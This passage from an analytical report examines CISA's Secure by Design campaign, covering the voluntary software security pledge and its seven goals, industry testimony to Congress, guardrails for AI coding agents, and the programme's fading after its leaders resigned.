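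Corridor sold protection for AI coding tools, so its two figures need particular caution. Cable did not explain in his statement how the company measured either one. Even if the 60% reduction is accurate, a 14-fold increase in code would still produce more than five times as many flaws, assuming the rate without guidance stayed the same.

The guidance is sensible. Before an agent starts work on the booking system, the company can tell it to use parameterised queries everywhere and explain which staff may see which patients. This gives the agent information it could not have learned from other people's code. Cable asked Congress to let federal agencies and their contractors use AI coding, but to require such guardrails. The law firm Pillsbury read this as a sign that the security of AI coding may become an issue in government contracts.

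Cable also wanted manufacturers to use AI on old code. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026), he said that companies whose products state and local governments rely on should do more to secure them with the most advanced models. He told the subcommittee that security rewrites that once took years and cost millions of dollars now take weeks and cost thousands. If that is typical, owning security outcomes becomes much less expensive for manufacturers. In the booking system example, a redesign done in one-thirtieth of the original time would take 100 hours, the same as a single patch, so the manufacturer would have its own reason to do it.

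The ownership argument fits open source software less well, because often no manufacturer is selling it. Cable proposed that Congress fund a multi-billion-dollar nonprofit initiative to rewrite and maintain critical open source components. He also said that private companies share the responsibility for securing them.

Cable's approach to AI coding is not entirely consistent with Secure by Design. CISA and its partners wrote that the software industry needs "more secure products, not more security products". The maker of a coding agent is a software manufacturer, so by this reasoning it should build in basic protections at no extra charge. Cable instead put most of the duty on companies that use the agents, and Corridor sold them a separate product. This is partly defensible because an agent's maker does not know, for example, which receptionist at a clinic may see which patients' records.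 But the maker can make parameterised queries the default without knowing anything about the clinic. Now that Corridor is joining Cognition, the principle implies that Cognition should include such protections in Devin for every customer.

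## The pledge and the response from industry

CISA could not compel software manufacturers to follow the 2023 principles, so the campaign depended on what they would agree to do. They readily agreed in general terms. A week after the first guide appeared, Cable and two colleagues wrote on CISA's blog that prominent technology companies, think tanks and analysts had said users carried too much of the burden. Other readers had pointed out that few manufacturers used the known techniques, or that the idea was old and other industries called it product quality or safety engineering. Cable and his colleagues agreed that the idea was old and blamed the slow progress mainly on economic incentives.

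CISA staff selected these reactions, and a company risked nothing by praising the guide. Companies were more cautious when CISA asked them to commit publicly.

### Negotiating the pledge

Cable recalled that companies expected the first draft to get no traction. This fits the account of Jim Richberg, who co-led the negotiations for industry and worked for Fortinet, a large maker of firewalls. Richberg testified at a House subcommittee hearing on 5 December 2024 that the 2023 guide described the potential of secure by design but gave neither manufacturers nor customers an adequate road map (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Design vs. Default*, 2025).

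In late 2023, CISA began work on a pledge with the IT Sector Coordinating Council, the body through which technology companies deal with the agency. Richberg said that CISA did the drafting, but the two sides reworked the pledge five or six times. They looked for goals that a small business could achieve and a large one could exceed, and let each company choose its methods. CISA insisted that companies sign up to every goal so that none could pick only the easy ones.

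The drafters considered requiring a phishing-resistant form of MFA, such as one tied cryptographically to the user's phone, because an attacker can intercept a code sent by text message. They decided that this was too much for start-ups and accepted any form of MFA. Andrew Garbarino, the subcommittee's chairman, asked whether the minimum in a security pledge shouldn't itself be secure. Richberg replied that any MFA is better than a password alone and that a later version of the pledge could require more.

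Heather Adkins, Google's vice president for security engineering, told the same hearing that passkeys, which replace passwords, were now the most usable option and far safer than text-message codes, which she wanted American companies to drop. Her testimony weakens the case for the low minimum, at least for large manufacturers.

Cable described the finished pledge as ambitious but not unrealistic. *CISA's Secure by Design initiative in limbo after key leaders resign* (2025), a Cybersecurity Dive report republished by TechCentral.ie, gave a less flattering account, stating that CISA had originally wanted firmer commitments and that industry executives pushed back. The MFA compromise suggests that this account is right and that CISA accepted a weaker pledge to get companies' support.

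### Seven goals without enforcement

In May 2024, CISA announced that 68 companies had signed, including Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They agreed to work towards seven goals:

| Goal | What a company works towards within a year | Evidence it could publish |
|---|---|---|
| MFA | Measurably more use of MFA across its products | Share of users and administrators with MFA |
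| Default passwords | Fewer passwords shared by every copy of a product | Number of products that still have them |
| Vulnerability classes | A significant reduction in at least one class | Root causes of its CVE records over time |
| Security patches | More customers installing patches | Share of customers on each version |
| Vulnerability disclosure policy | A policy that lets outsiders test products without fear of legal action | The policy itself |
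| CVE records | An accurate CWE entry and product identifier in every record, and prompt records for serious flaws | Complete records |
| Evidence of intrusions | Better means for customers to discover and investigate attacks | Policies on what the product logs and for how long |

The disclosure goal, which also requires companies to let researchers publish their findings, closely matches what Cable said he wanted in 2023. The match is consistent with his statement that he created the pledge, but it doesn't prove that he wrote this goal.

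Companies that sign CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* promise to make a good-faith effort towards its goals over the following year. A company that makes measurable progress towards a goal should publish an explanation of how it did so. If it makes none, CISA encourages it to report what it tried, both privately to the agency and in public. The pledge is not legally binding, and CISA neither enforces it nor verifies that companies keep to it. The published reports will probably make signatories look more successful than they are, because a company that made no progress can stay silent.

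Companies also choose where to make progress. The manufacturer of the booking system could meet the goal on vulnerability classes by reducing cross-site scripting without fixing its SQL injection flaws. It could also start with a few products and publish a roadmap for the others. For the MFA goal, CISA would count participation in work on long-term standards if the company showed how this would lead to measurable progress. That is hard to reconcile with the agency's advice in October 2023 not to judge security by effort alone.

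CISA was more specific in its list of product security bad practices, which it drafted in October 2024 and revised in January 2025. The list covers practices that the agency considers especially dangerous in software for critical infrastructure, such as building SQL commands from users' text, shipping default passwords, and starting a new product in a memory-unsafe language when a safer one would work. The list is voluntary too, but a buyer can more easily ask whether a product has a default password than judge whether its manufacturer has made "measurable progress". Cable told CyberScoop that most of the flaws Chinese groups had exploited in routers and similar devices were on the list.

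### What the witnesses told Congress

The December 2024 hearing is the fullest record of industry opinion on the campaign, though it included only four witnesses. Adkins, Richberg and Shane Fry, the chief technology officer of RunSafe Security, worked for companies that had signed the pledge. Srinivas Mukkamala sat on the boards of the university New Mexico Tech and the utility El Paso Electric. He had been chief product officer at Ivanti, one of the original signatories. All four supported Secure by Design but had different complaints about it.

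They agreed that removing vulnerability classes was the hardest goal. Adkins said that a company has to change how its developers work and has little control over the open source and third-party code in its products. Google gave its developers tools that produce safe code by default, so they don't have to remember every security rule. She said this had kept many common weaknesses, including SQL injection, out of Google's code. Mukkamala pointed out that many developers have no training in software security, and that the owner of an old program may not have its source code.

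Adkins made the fewest criticisms of the pledge itself. She preferred to speak of "complexities" and warned that a company that invites vulnerability reports before improving its software will receive thousands describing flaws it already knows about.

Fry praised Secure by Design as a "North Star" but worried about how long manufacturers would take to reach it. RunSafe had needed about six months to rewrite its own relatively small codebase in Rust, a memory safe language. Companies that make equipment for critical infrastructure had told him that parts of Secure by Design would take them eight to 15 years or more. He cited an analyst's estimate that rewriting the world's older software would cost $40 trillion to $70 trillion. The analyst extrapolated from the cost of fixing the Y2K date problem, so the figure is very rough.

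Fry also overstated what CISA wanted. He said Secure by Design guides manufacturers of infrastructure equipment to rewrite all their C and C++ code, but the pledge lets a company tackle another class of flaw instead or publish a plan that starts with its most important code. He urged CISA to promote commercial products that block memory attacks without a rewrite, and RunSafe sells such a product. His worry about delay is still reasonable, since customers need protection while manufacturers replace old code. But his cost argument is weaker now. He said in 2024 that automated tools could do only about 5% of the work of converting code to Rust, while Cable told Congress in 2026 that AI had cut security rewrites from years to weeks.

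Fry also complained that none of the major manufacturers of industrial control systems had signed the pledge. CISA had left physical products out of it, although companies could choose to include them. Industrial control systems run power plants and waterworks, where a successful attack can do more harm than the theft of a database.

Richberg explained that CISA could not simply extend the pledge to industrial manufacturers because their customers keep equipment for about 30 years, compared with three or four for office technology, and put safety and reliability ahead of security. CISA had tried to adapt the pledge for these manufacturers, but Richberg thought it had rushed and would have to start again. The exclusion was understandable, but it left a large gap in a campaign run by the agency responsible for helping to protect critical infrastructure.

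### Buyers, mandates and resistance

Richberg's main criticism was that customers did not yet reward companies for signing. He often spoke to executives at major companies and found that few had heard of Secure by Design, though virtually all were interested in considering it when they bought software. He suggested a publicity campaign and a logo for signatories. A serious drawback of the logo is that many buyers would assume somebody had checked the product, when the company had only made a promise.

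In an open letter to suppliers in April 2025, JPMorganChase's security chief, Patrick Opet, complained that competition had led software companies to put new features ahead of security. He said the bank had had to cut off compromised suppliers several times in the previous three years, and he wanted suppliers to build in security or switch it on by default. An open letter, even from a large bank, is weaker than a contract that makes payment depend on the product's security.

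Mukkamala did not think good faith was enough. He recalled that in 2005 the Department of Homeland Security had started a similar voluntary programme, Build Security In, and that manufacturers had promised to follow it. Almost 20 years later, Congress was discussing the same flaws. He wanted each signatory to list which of its products the pledge covered and to publish a timeline for fixing old software. He also wanted CISA to specify which classes of vulnerability companies should reduce, and Congress to create a software safety standard and make manufacturers liable for harm.

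The subcommittee's Republicans opposed mandates. Garbarino said the initiative had worked because it was voluntary, and that CISA would lose companies' cooperation if they were forced to meet requirements they could not satisfy. Mike Ezell of Mississippi called mandates duplicative and costly. Bennie Thompson, the full committee's senior Democrat, praised the initiative but wanted the subcommittee to examine the limits of a programme with no enforcement.

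Fry gave the best evidence for a general mandate, though he did not ask for one. He said that industrial manufacturers had mostly discussed how they might comply with Secure by Design, but began assigning engineers to compliance once the EU had adopted its Cyber Resilience Act. This is one executive's impression of the companies he deals with, some of which were outside the pledge's scope, but it suggests that a law led them to act when guidance had not. He expected American customers to benefit too, because the two sets of requirements overlap so much.

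According to TechCentral.ie, some companies worried that CISA's voluntary approach was in effect an attempt to regulate software security. In March 2025, the Business Software Alliance, a major trade group, asked the White House to "end the use of quasi-regulatory actions" in cybersecurity. The request did not name Secure by Design, so it is not clear evidence that the group opposed the pledge.

### Did peer pressure work?

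In his exit interview, Cable said that the pledge had worked partly because of peer pressure and partly because companies wanted to align with CISA and other governments. He pointed to the progress reports on CISA's website as evidence that companies were acting on their commitments.

Peer pressure may well have helped with recruitment. Richberg counted 68 signatories in May 2024 and 251 by early December. Cable put the total at over 250 in January 2025, and reporters used the same figure in April. But signing took little effort and brought good publicity, so the count shows that companies wanted to be on the list but is weak evidence of how many changed their products.

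The companies' own results, as they described them to the House subcommittee, are a mixed test of his claim:

- Google had paid 18,500 rewards, worth nearly $59 million, to people who reported vulnerabilities. It started counting in 2010, 14 years before the pledge.
- Fortinet said that it had found nearly 80% of the vulnerabilities discovered in its products in 2023 itself. That was also before the pledge. Among its progress since signing, it listed the removal of default passwords and automatic updates for products that smaller organisations typically use, but it did not say how many customers these changes had reached.
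- RunSafe had begun producing a list of the components in each version of its software since signing. Fry said the pledge had accelerated the company's plans to be more open about its security.

RunSafe is the clearest case of a company changing its behaviour because of the pledge, though the change is modest. Fry said it felt hypocritical for a security company not to follow the practices itself, a motive closer to professional pride than to peer pressure. Adkins traced Google's approach back more than 20 years, long before the pledge, so the company's record mainly shows that a large manufacturer can do this work.

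Garbarino later sent the four witnesses written questions. He asked whether the initiative was making products more secure, which of the pledge's measures their companies had already adopted, and what signing had cost them. None had replied when the House Committee on Homeland Security published the record. Without those answers, it is hard to separate the pledge's effects from what companies were already doing.

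It is even harder to establish whether customers suffered fewer break-ins. When questioning Richberg, Garbarino mentioned reports that hackers backed by China may have exploited flaws in Fortinet's products. This shows why signing the pledge is poor evidence that a company's products are safe, but it doesn't show that the pledge failed. Fortinet says it makes more than half of the firewalls sold worldwide, so attackers have good reason to study its products, and a company can't remove every old flaw in a few months.

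A proper test would compare attacks on signatories' products before and after they signed with attacks on similar products from other companies, adjusting for how many customers each company has. None of the witnesses offered such a comparison. Ari Schwartz, a former White House cybersecurity official, said in April 2025 that he had seen the results of the advisers' efforts and that "we are all more secure" because of them. His opinion is informed, but he gave no measurements. Cable's claim reasonably explains why companies signed, and the testimony offers some support for what it says they did next, but it remains unproven that their customers are safer.

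### The programme after its leaders left

Lord and Zabierek, the last two of the three senior advisers who had run the campaign, resigned from CISA in April 2025. The acting director, Bridget Bean, said the agency was still committed to the principles but that its approach would "evolve". A person familiar with the project told reporters that companies would "clap back" if CISA promoted the pledge again, and that the agency might renew it with so few resources that it would effectively end.

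Lord and Zabierek continued the work at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, where both had become senior vice presidents by July 2025, according to MeriTalk. Zabierek announced that Cable would make a "special guest appearance" in their efforts there. One of their first events was a panel on the future of the CVE programme, which had almost shut down that April.

In November 2026, Zabierek and Lord launched the nonprofit Software Safety Institute, which they said would measure the state of software security, something the pledge had never done reliably. They had also joined a colleague from the think tank in advising the government on its National Vulnerability Database, which adds detail to CVE records. They argued that the database's main problem was that nobody held the creators of the records accountable for their quality, rather than a shortage of staff or computing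 capacity. They wanted software makers to take that responsibility, which would turn one of the pledge's voluntary goals into a duty.

The campaign has become much less prominent at CISA. In its cybersecurity plan for the 2024 to 2026 fiscal years, CISA made products that are "secure by design and default" part of its vision. CISA published its new strategy, *CISA 2030*, on 26 October 2026. *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years* (Starks, 2026) lists guidance and best practices on software security among the strategy's objectives, but does not mention Secure by Design. *CISA 2030 Sets Out ‘Aggressive, Anticipatory’ Cyber Defense Strategy* (Coker, 2026) and *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out* (Pogorelec, 2026) do not mention it either.

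The emphasis has changed as well. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, wrote in the foreword that a strong defence might not prevent every intrusion, and that the agency had to be ready to detect intruders quickly and remove them. He called on technology manufacturers to act, but alongside infrastructure owners and operators. Geller (2026), in *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*, reported that the plan gives special attention to supply-chain security, including guidance on organisations' dependence on third parties. This work could overlap substantially with Secure by Design, although advising customers about risky suppliers is different from putting pressure on the suppliers themselves.

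Geller (2026) reported on 11 November, in *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*, that an internal memo from Andersen set priorities in those three areas. "Systemic action" could include removing whole classes of vulnerability, but it does not commit CISA to reviving the pledge. The agency has promised to explain within 180 days of publication, by late April 2027, how it will carry out the strategy and measure the results.
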